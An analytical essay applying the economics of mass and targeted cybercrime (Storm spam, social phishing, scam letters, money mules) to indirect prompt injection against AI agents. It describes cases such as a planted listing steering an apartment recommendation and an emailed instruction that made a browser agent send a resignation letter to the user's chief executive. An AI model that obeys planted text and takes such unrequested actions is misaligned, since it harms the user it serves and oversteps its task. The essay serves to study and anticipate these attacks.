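# The economics of mass and targeted attacks, applied to prompt injection against AI agents

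## Planted instructions and the two kinds of attacker

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which the attacker writes text that the model treats as instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in a web page, email or file that someone else's AI system reads while doing its work. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

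A chatbot that obeys the wrong person can mislead its user. An AI agent can do more damage because it is a language model that uses tools to browse, send email, run code or pay for things. Thieves can exploit this, but a landlord, a job applicant or a prankster can also plant instructions for an agent, and "planter" here means any of them. Who plants instructions, how often and against which users depends a good deal on what planting costs and what it brings in. Researchers worked out much of this economics by studying spam and fraud, years before agents existed.

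### From a planted page to an action

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find an apartment that meets certain criteria. The agent searches and reads several listings. In one of them, the landlord has added a sentence telling AI readers to pick this apartment whatever the user prefers. The model now has that sentence in its context alongside the user's request. If the model treats it as part of that request, the agent recommends the landlord's apartment, and the recommendation looks ordinary to the user.

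An agent with access to a mailbox can stray further from its task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated testing found against its own browser agent. The attack began with an email containing instructions, planted in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

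David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the confusion in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for a name or an address, and a carelessly built website runs them. Programmers can prevent this because a database handles commands and data differently, and a properly written query keeps the two separate. A language model receives the user's request and the landlord's listing as one run of text and predicts what comes next, without distinguishing commands from data. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that programmers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

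Developers use tags to mark which text came from the user, which came from a tool such as a browser, and which the model produced as reasoning. The model should take information from tool text and ignore any orders in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model keeps track of these tags internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which tag surrounded a passage. They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening and found that the style of the text outweighed the tags. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text.

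That matters because the planter chooses the style of the planted text, while the developer controls the tags. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal confusion about the source was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest.

Most attempts still fail, at least against one well-defended product. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the model refuses in most of the cases the company knows of because of its safety training. Ye and colleagues suspect that such refusals depend largely on memorised attack patterns. If they are right, a low success rate for attacks with familiar wording is poor evidence of how the model will respond to new wording.

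### Where a planter can write

Different channels admit different planters and give them different knowledge of the reader.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Can the planter know who will read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | The site's owner, or an intruder | No, though the topic narrows the audience |
| Comments, reviews and social posts | Usually anyone with an account | No, again apart from the topic |
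| Advertisements | Anyone who pays an advertising network | Not by name; the network sells broad audience categories |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Yes, but not whether an agent handles the mailbox |
| Calendar invitations | Usually anyone who has the address | Yes, with the same doubt about the agent |
| Shared files | Anyone with editing rights, or the sender of a document | Usually: a colleague, a client, an employer |
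| Code repositories | Maintainers, and outsiders whose contributions they accept | Partly: developers who use that code, and their coding agents |

Greshake and colleagues separate passive methods, where the planter waits for a system to retrieve the text, from active ones such as email, where the planter delivers it. A page may get a million human visitors and no agents, so a passive planter who wants agents has to get the page in front of them, for instance by pushing it up the search rankings. Email solves the problem of finding the reader, but the message does nothing until the user gives the agent a task that leads it there. The resignation letter, for example, depended on somebody wanting an out-of-office reply.

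The channels also differ in what the agent reading them can access. An agent comparing apartments may need no access to private accounts, while an agent that reads email can access the mailbox. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate a victim, extract data and turn on a boiler. Attacks planted in code have less predictable results. When Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in a software package to sway a code-completion tool, the attack worked in small examples but was much less effective inside larger programs.

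### Costs that grow with the number of victims, and costs that barely do

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed sorting attacks by the way their cost grows. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, writes C(N) for the cost of attacking N users and asks what happens when N doubles:

- Scalable attack: C(2N) is far less than 2 × C(N).
- Targeted, or non-scalable, attack: C(2N) = 2 × C(N).

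Phishing email is the standard example of a scalable attack. An attacker with the infrastructure in place pays hardly more to send ten million messages than five million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) reported from Herley's talk. The standard example of a targeted attack is a message based on research into its recipient, since the second recipient takes as much research as the first. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley classes any attack that the attacker cannot fully automate as non-scalable. By that definition, scalable attacks are a minority of attack types, even though they are the ones most people see every day.

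Unlike in ordinary usage, "targeted" here describes the cost of reaching each additional victim. Greshake and colleagues class an injection aimed at people who search for a certain topic as targeted. By Herley's test it is scalable, because reaching a thousand more searchers costs the attacker nothing extra. Email attacks can be either, depending on whether the sender writes one message for everyone or a new one for each person.

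Three quantities decide whether an attack pays. Reach, N, is the number of people or agents exposed to it. Yield, Y, is the share of those on whom it succeeds. Extractable value, V, is what the attacker can in the end gain from one success, averaged over the successes. Herley combines them:

profit = N × Y × V − C(N)

Scalable and targeted attacks become profitable under different conditions because their costs differ. A scalable attack with a fixed total cost F makes money once N exceeds F ÷ (Y × V), so it can be profitable even with a tiny yield and a tiny value if it reaches enough targets. To take invented figures, a planted instruction that costs $100 to devise and place, works on one agent in a thousand and brings in $2 per success needs more than 50,000 agents to read it. A targeted attack that costs c per victim makes money only when V exceeds c ÷ Y, however many similar victims the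 attacker pursues. An attacker who spends $50 on each victim and succeeds with one in five must gain more than $250 from each success.

The compliance rate, the share of trials in which a model follows a planted instruction, sets an upper limit on yield, which may be much lower. OpenAI describes a 2025 email attack that worked in half of the tests with one particular user request, but that figure holds only for users who ask for something similar. An attacker can also get nothing when the model complies, because OpenAI has added a check that detects when an agent is about to send information from a conversation to an outsider, and then blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it.

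Herley includes in the cost, C, the search for worthwhile victims and the work of turning access into money. He also argues that C is never quite zero, because attackers would aim a free attack at everybody all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. Adding a hidden line to a page the attacker already owns costs almost nothing. The expense lies in finding wording that works, drawing agents to the page and collecting the proceeds.

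Agents may suit scalable attacks unusually well because so many of them run on the same few models. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) studies agents that trade shares on the news, and its imagined attacker can only post in public. One post reaches every agent that reads the feed, and agents with near-identical instructions tend to react alike. This attacker posts false news rather than planting instructions, but the cost grows in the same way. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) points out that Herley's contrast between linear and slower cost growth leaves out other shapes. In one example, an attacker gains nothing from breaking a protocol's protections four times, but reaches every participant on the fifth. An injection that takes weeks to perfect against one model, and then works on most agents built on it, would have a cost curve of roughly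 that shape.

### Too few attackers to go round

Herley argues that the traditional textbook model of security, with one defender and one determined attacker, fits a single pair but can't describe a whole population. In that model, the attacker tries everything until something works, so the defender has to block everything. But Herley was considering two billion internet users. Even if there were two million attackers, which he puts at about a third of the number of software developers in the world, each would have a thousand users to deal with, so it is numerically impossible for every user to have a persistent personal attacker.

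His objection is partly logical. Blocking every attack is sufficient for safety, and it is necessary for someone whom a tireless attacker has singled out. It cannot be necessary for everyone, because many people ignore most security advice and are not in trouble every day. The textbook rule also gives no help in choosing between precautions, because it treats a defence with one gap as no better than no defence. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, gives the example of a dog's name, which will occasionally open its owner's bank account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts it would open are worth, so attackers mostly don't exploit that weakness.

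The ratio of a thousand to one gives no protection against scalable attacks, since one attacker can reach millions of users, and Herley concludes that everyone has to defend against those. The ratio does rule out an attacker studying each user's agent, mailbox and habits, but only if a human has to do the studying. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from much the same division, between attackers who concentrate on one valuable target and attackers who target millions, and expect language models to let attackers do both. Hetzel and colleagues also doubt that personalised mass attacks are still unprofitable, as Herley held.

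### Planters who need no profit

Herley first divides cybercrime by motive into financial and non-financial, and applies the profit condition only to the financial kind. A non-financial attacker has often achieved his goal once he gets in. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of Herley's article, mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Herley thinks anyone hoping to make money from those hours would have been disappointed.

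Such motives are not new. Carlini and colleagues cite the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program that they attribute to curiosity, and the hackers who in 1996 changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". They also list the theft of trade secrets and operations against another country's infrastructure, but set all of these aside to focus on financial motives.

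Studies of planted instructions also have to account for people who aren't trying to steal or destroy anything. In 2026, Google searched an archive of the public web for injections and found pranks that change an assistant's tone, site owners telling AI systems how to summarise their pages, businesses promoting themselves, and sites trying to keep AI systems away. It found only a small number of attempts at theft or destruction. One site lured AI systems to a page that streams text without end, apparently to waste their resources.

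The profit identity fits these planters to different degrees. A business that wants recommendations makes its money from willing customers, so it can skip the hard step of cashing in stolen access. A site owner fending off scrapers gains only less unwanted traffic and perhaps a smaller hosting bill, but the instruction takes almost no effort to add and can stay up for years. A prankster earns no revenue but still has limited time, which is better spent on one page that many agents read than on a separate effort for each victim.

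States are the hardest attackers to classify. Greshake and colleagues imagine a government that plants instructions where whistle-blowers or journalists on sensitive subjects are likely to go, so that the AI system coaxes them into revealing their real names. Such a government may spend more on one person than that person owns, and a person's bank balance does not predict their risk. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* leaves open for research the question of which types of target are most at risk from non-financial attacks.

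## A spam campaign of 350 million emails

Outsiders rarely see an attacker's costs or income. In 2008 Joshua Corman of IBM estimated that a single spam network, Storm, earned millions of dollars a day, but there was no public data to check the claim. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) collected data from inside the network for *Spamalytics*. Herley then used their counts to calculate what a targeted attacker would have to achieve to match a mass attacker with the same budget.

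### Inside the Storm botnet

Storm was a botnet, a network of computers that criminals had infected and controlled remotely. Master servers issued orders, proxies passed the orders down and delivery reports back up, and infected machines called workers sent the spam. Storm used any infected machine that could be reached from the internet as a proxy, so Kanich and colleagues infected eight of their own machines to serve as proxies. Over the experiment, 75,869 workers connected to these machines.

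Each order consisted of a message template, a list of email addresses, and sets of words and links to fill the template with. As orders passed through their proxies, the researchers replaced the criminals' links with links to their own websites. One site was a close copy of the online pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but got an error page when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempt as a sale, although they could not know whether the buyer would have completed the purchase or had a valid card. They argued that the experiment could only reduce harm, because the workers would otherwise have sent the same emails through other proxies, with links to the real shop.

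The pharmacy emails went out over 26 days in March and April 2008. A smaller campaign presented Storm's own malware as software for viewing an electronic postcard. The researchers replaced that malware with a harmless program that reported back when somebody ran it.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the workers' lists | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Emails that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
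| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Purchases attempted, or programs run | 28 | 316 |
| Yield per email | 8 in 100 million | 378 in 100 million |

It took more than 12 million pharmacy emails to produce one sale. The 28 purchases totaled $2,731.88, an average of just under $100, and all but one included male-enhancement products.

The yield is low partly because most of the emails never reached a reader. Mail servers accepted fewer than a quarter, and spam filters then removed many of those. The researchers had added their own test accounts to the address lists. Hotmail let none of the spam into those inboxes, and Gmail let in about 7 pharmacy emails in 100,000. Among people who visited the shop, one in 376 tried to buy. An AI agent's compliance rate is more comparable to the one in 376 than to the 8 in 100 million, because testers usually measure it on agents that have already read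 the planted text.

It is less clear whether the campaign made money. Kanich and colleagues estimated that their proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which implies that revenue from the whole pharmacy campaign averaged roughly $7,000 a day, and would have reached $3.5 million a year if the campaign had never paused. The spammers probably had to share that with the pharmacy. Anecdotal reports put the price of hiring a spammer at just under $80 per million emails, so sending 350 million would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what the 28 buyers would have paid. The researchers' best explanation is that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves on their own network, and that their main expense was the equivalent of two or three good programmers.

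The researchers also warned others against using these rates to justify assumptions in other contexts. Herley's comparison is therefore most useful for showing how the quantities interact, because the exact numbers would differ for another product or botnet.

### The same money at an hour per victim

Herley calls his mass attacker Carl and his targeted attacker Klara. Carl sends the pharmacy spam. Herley assumes that Carl just breaks even, so the 350 million emails cost about $2,800, or $8 per million. Klara has the same $2,800 but spends an hour on each victim. Even if her time costs only the US minimum wage, which was $7.25 an hour at the time, she can attack just 386 people, while Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many.

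That gap depends on the break-even assumption. At the retail price of $80 per million emails, it would shrink to a factor of about 90,000. But it could also be larger than estimated, because an hour is a modest allowance for Klara to study someone, write to them and follow up, and a skilled attacker's time is worth more than the minimum wage.

To find out when Klara does as well as Carl, Herley compares their revenues, since their costs are equal by construction. Revenue is reach times yield times value, so she needs:

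her reach × her yield × her value ≥ his reach × his yield × his value

Dividing both sides by her reach, her value and his yield gives the condition in its useful form:

(her yield ÷ his yield) ≥ (his reach ÷ her reach) × (his value ÷ her value)

Klara has to make up for her smaller reach by succeeding more often, by picking richer victims, or both. In one of Herley's examples, Carl reaches 10,000 times as many people as Klara, but she gains 1,000 times as much from each success. She then matches him if her yield is ten times his (10,000 ÷ 1,000).

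If Klara sells the same pills at the same price, she earns no more per sale than Carl and needs 900,000 times his yield. Carl's yield is so low that this comes to only 28 sales from 386 people, or about 7%. Herley admits that Klara could compete when the mass attacker's yield is as low as spam's. At the postcard campaign's yield, however, 350 million emails would infect about 1,300 machines, and Klara could not match that even if she succeeded with all 386 people.

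Herley still thinks Klara shouldn't compete on yield alone. That amounts to competing on price, because she has to get each success at a lower cost than Carl does. When returns fall, Carl can send more email for almost nothing, but each additional victim takes Klara another hour. Herley compares her to a corner shop facing a chain and gives the usual advice for small producers, which is to leave the mass market and look for customers who are worth more.

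Some industry figures suggest that real attackers have done this. According to eWeek's *Spear Phishing More Profitable Than Mass Spam for Cyber-Criminals*, researchers at the network equipment company Cisco found that a victim of a targeted attack was worth roughly 40 times as much as a victim of a mass attack. At that ratio, Klara would need about 23,000 times Carl's yield, which for the pharmacy campaign means succeeding with just under 0.2% of her victims. Cisco also reports that targeted attacks have much higher conversion rates but need more expensive inputs, such as lists of valid addresses with known attributes. The 0.2% is only a rough guide, because Cisco's figures are a vendor's estimates and its mass attacks were not Storm's pill adverts. Still, targeted email can be more profitable than mass spam, as eWeek's headline claims, and this is consistent with Herley's argument as long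 as the victims are worth the extra effort.

### What personalisation can cost before it loses money

Carl could also borrow Klara's methods and make each email a little more personal. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) measured how much that helps. In April 2005 they sent harmless phishing emails to Indiana University students aged 18 to 24, without telling them beforehand. One group received a message that appeared to come from a friend. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university email address. The link led to a website that was visibly outside the university's domain and asked for the student's university password. The researchers counted a success only if the student entered a valid password. The university's own system checked the passwords, and the researchers did not store them.

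Of the 94 students in the control group, 15 (16%) gave up their passwords, compared with 349 (72%) of the 487 who got a message that seemed to come from a friend. A friend's name therefore made students about 4.5 times as likely to give up their passwords. The control group was small, and going by the ends of the two confidence intervals, the true figure could be anywhere from three to eight times.

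The comparison could understate or overstate the advantage of using a friend's name. Jagatic and colleagues suspect that the university address made even the control email somewhat convincing. If so, the advantage over a truly generic email would be larger. But they chose students who had published a good deal about themselves, and an attacker would have less information about most people.

How much can Carl pay for such an improvement? Personalising an email makes sense only if it costs less than the extra revenue it brings in:

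extra cost per email < (new yield − old yield) × value

In the pharmacy campaign, the original yield times the value was $0.000008 per email. Multiplying the yield by 4.5 adds 3.5 times that amount, so Carl can spend at most 3.5 × $0.000008 = $0.000028 on personalising each email, or $28 per million emails. A slide summary of Herley's paper gives a slightly lower limit of $0.00002, which leads to the same conclusion. At the minimum wage, $0.000028 buys about a seventieth of a second of work, so Carl can personalise his emails only if a computer does all of it.

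The limit is so low because an ordinary pharmacy email earned so little. Suppose an email already succeeds with 16% of its readers, as the control email did, and each success is worth $100. Raising the yield to 72% then adds about $56 per email, enough to pay for more than seven hours of work at the minimum wage. The same 4.5-fold gain can therefore justify spending a fraction of a second or most of a working day on an email, depending on what the email earned before. For agents, the effort worth spending to tailor an injection likewise depends heavily on how much a generic injection already earns each time an agent reads it.

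Personalisation can also be automated. Jagatic and colleagues used ordinary web-scraping tools on social networks to quickly build a database of tens of thousands of friendships. Once they had written the scripts, adding another thousand students would have taken little extra work. By Herley's test of how costs grow with the number of targets, that attack was closer to scalable than to targeted. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to extend such automation much further.

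### Value has to be concentrated and visible

If Klara needs victims who are worth more than average, such people must exist and she must be able to recognise them. Herley calls these conditions concentration and visibility of value.

Concentration means that a few people hold much of the value. If everyone's account were worth the same, Klara could do no better than pick victims at random, which Carl does far more cheaply. But many things people want to steal are very unequally distributed. Herley writes that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, because a small number of very rich people pull the average up. His argument holds as long as most people fall below the average, because choosing one of them lowers what Klara earns per victim.

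Fame and professional output are skewed in a similar way. Herley uses a rule of thumb that half the papers in a scientific field come from the square root of the number of scientists in it. In a field of 10,000, 100 people would write half the papers. An attacker who wanted unpublished research could ignore nearly everyone else.

The visibility of an account's value matters just as much. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 accounts are worth $10 each and the other ten are worth $10,000 each, and that an attacker needs more than $250 from each success to cover her costs. She makes a profit if she can tell which accounts are the valuable ones, because each success then brings in $10,000. If she has to choose at random, her average success is worth about $110 and she loses money.

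According to Threatpost's report on Herley's talk, an attacker usually has little idea whether a particular computer holds banking passwords or anything else that is easy to sell, and finding out takes time and effort that reduce the profit. Attackers therefore have to choose victims with only partial information about their value, and the old Nigerian scam letters were one way of doing so.

These conditions help explain why so many people neglect security without coming to harm. Klara ignores someone with a weak password and an ordinary bank balance because she expects to gain too little from an attack. That protection disappears if the person becomes rich or well known, or takes a job with access to something valuable.

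### Mass attacks lower the price of what they steal

Carl makes things worse for Klara, and eventually for himself, by flooding the market. When a mass attack on some asset works, other attackers copy it, and stolen passwords and infected computers accumulate faster than anyone can use them. Herley compares this to industrialisation, in which mass production turned many goods into commodities that sold mainly on price. The value of a success, V, therefore falls as more attackers go after the same thing.

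Herley reports in his later article that criminals could buy infected computers in developed countries for about $100 to $180 per thousand. Sellers of stolen banking credentials asked fractions of a penny for each dollar in the account, largely because the money was so difficult to get out. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

At those prices, the 316 computers that the postcard emails would have infected were worth between $32 and $57. The spammers would have paid about $670 to send the emails even at Herley's break-even cost. The prices come from a later market, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the computers were worth more to Storm's owners as additional spam senders than as goods to sell. If Klara spends an hour infecting each ordinary computer and then sells it, she earns at most 18 cents an hour.

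Carl's attacks are also easy to notice because, as Herley points out, contacting millions of people alerts defenders and potential competitors. Kanich and colleagues saw this happen to Storm. Of the workers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared at some point on a widely used blacklist of spam senders. Most were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of those added later were added within an hour and a half. Antivirus companies learned to detect the researchers' own harmless program within a few days of its release.

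Storm's owners adapted to some of this. Their templates varied the subject line and wording for each address to get past filters that look for identical text. Software made these changes at almost no cost per email and without regard to who the recipient was, so emails with different wording can still belong to the same mass attack.

### Predictions for planted instructions

An attacker who plants instructions for AI agents can work like Carl, using the same text for every agent, or like Klara, studying a particular company and what its agent can access. If the same economics apply, two predictions follow.

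**Most injections will be generic, and planters will reuse them.** They will appear in the same or nearly the same words on many unrelated pages, and will contain instructions that almost any agent could follow, without mentioning a particular user or employer. Planters who vary the wording will mostly do it by machine to avoid detection, as Storm's owners did. Reuse makes injections easier to stop, since developers can train models to refuse familiar wording and can filter it out. But a planter has to produce new wording only once to use it against many users, which is still less work than researching each one.

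**Attackers will put effort into individual victims only when they can see that the agent's owner is a valuable target.** The obvious candidates are companies with well-known assets, executives, and developers whose software many others install. These attacks will probably come mainly through email, shared files and code repositories, where the attacker has some idea who will read the text.

The prediction about individual effort is the less certain of the two, because agents may be much more profitable victims than the readers of pharmacy spam. Suppose that a planted instruction earns $0.002 each time an agent reads it, as in the earlier invented example. A 4.5-fold improvement would then be worth $0.007 per agent, which is 250 times the limit for Storm's emails. That would pay for only about three and a half seconds of human work at the minimum wage, but it could pay for a useful amount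 of computing. If a machine could personalise an attack for less than a cent, Carl and Klara would be harder to tell apart, and ordinary users would start to see attacks written for them.

Demonstrations by security researchers can't settle whether Herley's model fits prompt injection. Many of them show that a carefully prepared injection works against one agent in one situation, such as the email that made OpenAI's browser agent send a resignation letter. But a large-scale attack has to be profitable on average, as *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* argues for attacks on people, and success in one scenario doesn't show that it would be. Better evidence would come from counting the injections that attackers have actually planted for agents to read, and checking how many share their wording and how many name a target. If a large share were written by hand for the agents of people with nothing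 unusual to steal, the model would be a poor guide to prompt injection.

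## The Nigerian scam letter: finding victims and getting the money out

The sender of a Nigerian scam letter claims to know of a fortune in West Africa and offers the reader a share of it in return for help. Anyone who answers enters a long correspondence, and those who still believe the story at the end send the scammer their own money. Most people find the letters comical, which Herley argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) works to the scammer's advantage. The emails, like pharmacy spam, cost almost nothing to send, but a person has to answer every reply. The scam therefore begins as a scalable attack and becomes a targeted one, and the scammer has to avoid spending hours on people who will never pay.

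### When attacking everyone pays

Herley's model starts with a population of N people, of whom M are viable targets. The victim density, d, is M ÷ N. Attacking a viable target brings a net gain of G. Attacking anyone else loses the attacker C, the cost of the attempt. With the scam letter, the attack begins when the scammer starts corresponding with someone, because that is when the costs begin.

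An attacker who goes after all N people can expect to make:

N × (d × G − (1 − d) × C)

This is positive when d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C. Adding d × C to both sides gives d × (G + C) > C, so attacking everyone pays only if:

d > C ÷ (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, for example, a success has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

A rich target is not necessarily viable. Herley points out that everybody knows who the richest people in the world are, but attacking them doesn't reliably make money. An attacker who steals a banking password but can't move the money irreversibly has failed and still paid C.

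### Choosing whom to pursue

When viable targets are so rare that attacking everyone would be unprofitable, the attacker has to guess who they are. A false positive is a non-viable target he attacks, and a false negative is a viable target he leaves alone. Herley writes tp for the true positive rate, which is the share of viable targets that the attacker attacks, and fp for the false positive rate, which is the share of non-viable targets that the attacker attacks.

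Suppose that the attacker gives each person a score based on what he can see, such as their address or job, and attacks everyone above some threshold. A strict threshold picks out mostly good prospects. As he relaxes it he reaches more viable targets, but he also wastes effort on more of the others. Each small step raises tp by some amount Δtp, which earns him d × Δtp × G per head of population, and raises fp by Δfp, which costs him (1 − d) × Δfp × C. He should stop when the two are equal:

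Δtp ÷ Δfp = ((1 − d) ÷ d) × (C ÷ G)

The left-hand side is the slope of the curve that plots tp against fp. The curve is steepest where the threshold is strictest, so a high slope means attacking only people who are almost certain to pay.

In Herley's example, the gain (G) is nine times the cost (C). Shown one viable and one non-viable person at random, the attacker ranks the viable one higher 90% of the time. The table applies Herley's rates to 10,000 people, with C at $1 and G at $9.

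| | One in 10 is viable | One in 100 is viable |
|---|---|---|
| Best slope | 1 | 11 |
| Viable targets | 1,000 | 100 |
| Viable targets attacked | 818 (81.8%) | 34 (34.0%) |
| Others attacked for nothing | 1,638 (18.2%) | 129 (1.3%) |
| Profit | $5,724 | $177 |
| Profit from attacking everyone | $0 | −$9,000 |

With a tenth as many viable targets, the attacker finds about 1/24 as many victims and makes about 1/32 of the profit. Two-thirds of the viable targets now escape, even though each would still return nine times the cost of an attack, because he can't attack them without also attacking too many people who yield nothing.

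The exact percentages depend on how well the attacker can tell people apart, and 90% is probably optimistic when victims are rare. In his later article, Herley considers an attacker who needs one success in every 20 attempts when one person in 10,000 is viable. That attacker has to find a visible feature about 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. A positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it, even though doctors have had decades of research and millions of cases to learn from. An attacker would need to find many victims to learn which features identify them, but he can't find many without already knowing those features.

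The attacker may also run out of money before any attack succeeds. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, Herley calculates a 37% chance that the first 1,000 all fail. If each attack costs $20, the attacker would then have lost $20,000 without knowing whether he had been unlucky or had misjudged the opportunity.

### Why an implausible letter pays

A scammer can't tell from an email address who is gullible, but he can write a letter that only gullible people will answer. Readers who have seen the scam before, look it up or ask a sensible relative drop out before he has spent any effort on them. He wastes effort on readers who correspond for a while and then refuse to pay, and a more believable letter would attract more of them.

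In an invented example, a believable letter brings 1,000 replies and 20 payments, while an absurd one brings 100 replies and 10 payments. Each reply takes $50 worth of work to pursue, and each victim pays $2,000. The believable letter finds twice as many victims but loses $10,000, while the absurd one makes $15,000.

Herley's evidence comes from a website that collects scam emails, 51% of which named Nigeria as the source of the money, while another 34% named some other West African country. He thinks scammers could easily have invented a less suspicious location, given how much else they invent. His explanation fits the economics of the scam well, but these percentages can't confirm it, because scammers who copied each other's letters would produce the same pattern. He also did not compare the results of two letters or see any scammer's accounts.

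If Herley is right, wasting scammers' time should be an effective defence. Some people already answer the letters for fun, and each of them lowers the density of real victims among the replies. In one version of his model, cutting the density from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the number of victims 45-fold, and cutting it from one in 100,000 to one in a million reduces the number 3,500-fold.

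### Reversible transfers and money mules

A scammer has his money once the victim wires it, but for someone who stole a banking password around 2010, the hard part was getting the money out. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, start from Regulation E, a US rule that limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. Most banks refund the full loss. If customers could easily send money irreversibly and untraceably, a dishonest customer could move their savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Florêncio and Herley conclude that banks can afford their guarantee only because they can reverse the transfers that a password allows.

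Thieves therefore use money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing they have found a job working from home. In one example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union, in a transfer that can't be reversed. Once the bank learns of the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. This leaves the mule, rather than the account holder, with a loss of $8,100, the same amount the thief gained.

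Passwords were much easier to come by than mules. Researchers who watched the Torpig botnet for ten days found 8,310 stolen banking passwords, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Most mules handled only one transfer before the bank caught on. Florêncio and Herley cite an estimate by Cisco that stolen credentials could outnumber the available mules by as much as 10,000 to one. Mules could also be unreliable. Krebs on Security (2019) describes recruiters who gave new mules menial tasks for days or weeks before sending them any money, apparently to weed out those who would turn up late. Lateness mattered because banks tried to reverse any transfer that a mule had not yet withdrawn.

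The shortage helps explain why stolen credentials were so cheap. Florêncio and Herley mention an offer to sell accounts holding $10 million for $500. Even if sellers got 5% of the balance, which is more than most asked, the other 95% would go to whoever emptied the account. These are asking prices, though, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published study that had observed a completed sale.

Phishers' choice of targets also suggests that ease of withdrawal mattered more than wealth. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) compares PayPal, which handled $12 billion of payments in 2007, with the four largest US investment firms, which managed about $4.75 trillion. Phishers aimed 40% of their websites at PayPal and less than 1% of their attacks at the four firms. PayPal exists to let strangers pay each other, whereas savers seldom send money out of an investment account.

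### What changed after 2012

These findings are about US consumers whose passwords had been stolen, at a time when most transfers were slow. Since then, criminals have increasingly persuaded victims to send the money themselves.

Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019) repeated their 2012 survey of the evidence in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value, although it had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. The new crimes large enough to mention included business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as someone such as a chief executive or a supplier and asks for a transfer. Clayton's *Plus Ça Change* (2019) reports that losses from this crime reported to the FBI's complaint centre rose from $226 million in 2014 to $1.3 billion in 2018, when they averaged about $64,000 per complaint. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a summary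 by Anderson and colleagues for Light Blue Touchpaper, reports a fall in crimes that infringe intellectual property, including sales of patent-infringing medicines, the trade behind the Storm emails.

Faster payments also gave banks less time to reverse a transfer. Toh (2024), in *Combating Authorized Push Payment Scams in Fast Payment Systems*, warns that the speed and finality of these payments attract fraudsters who trick people into sending money. In the United Kingdom, such scams cost victims more than £450 million in 2024. Westmore and Owen (2025), in *Following the Fraud*, studied £7.2 million that left known mules' accounts at Lloyds Bank in the summer of 2024. Of the money the mules received, nearly 28% was gone within 15 minutes and another 25% within the hour. Less than 15% remained after a day. The data come from one bank, whose parent company paid for the research.

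Criminals still needed mules. *Organized Financial Cybercrime* (Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on criminal groups and found that spending the proceeds safely remained a major bottleneck. Some groups recruited bank employees to raise withdrawal limits so that they needed fewer mules. Cryptocurrency does not appear to have replaced mules in the Lloyds data. Card payments to large cryptocurrency exchanges came to £54,049, less than 1% of the total, though some of the money may have reached an exchange later through other banks.

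Florêncio and Herley's argument therefore still applies to a thief who has only a password, but it applies much less to one who can get the account holder to pay. This distinction matters for AI agents because an agent that can make payments acts on the account holder's behalf.

### Four conditions for a viable agent

For a planter who wants money, an AI agent is a viable target only if it meets four conditions:

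- **It reads the planted text.**
- **It obeys the text.**
- **It holds useful powers**, such as access to a payment account or to valuable files.
- **Its actions lead to a gain that the planter can keep.**

Victim density is the share of agents that meet all four conditions. Suppose that 10% of a million agents read a planted page, 1% of those obey it, 5% of those can make payments, and the attacker keeps the money from 20% of those. Only ten of the million agents are then viable targets. If any of the four shares is zero, there are no viable targets, however high the other shares are.

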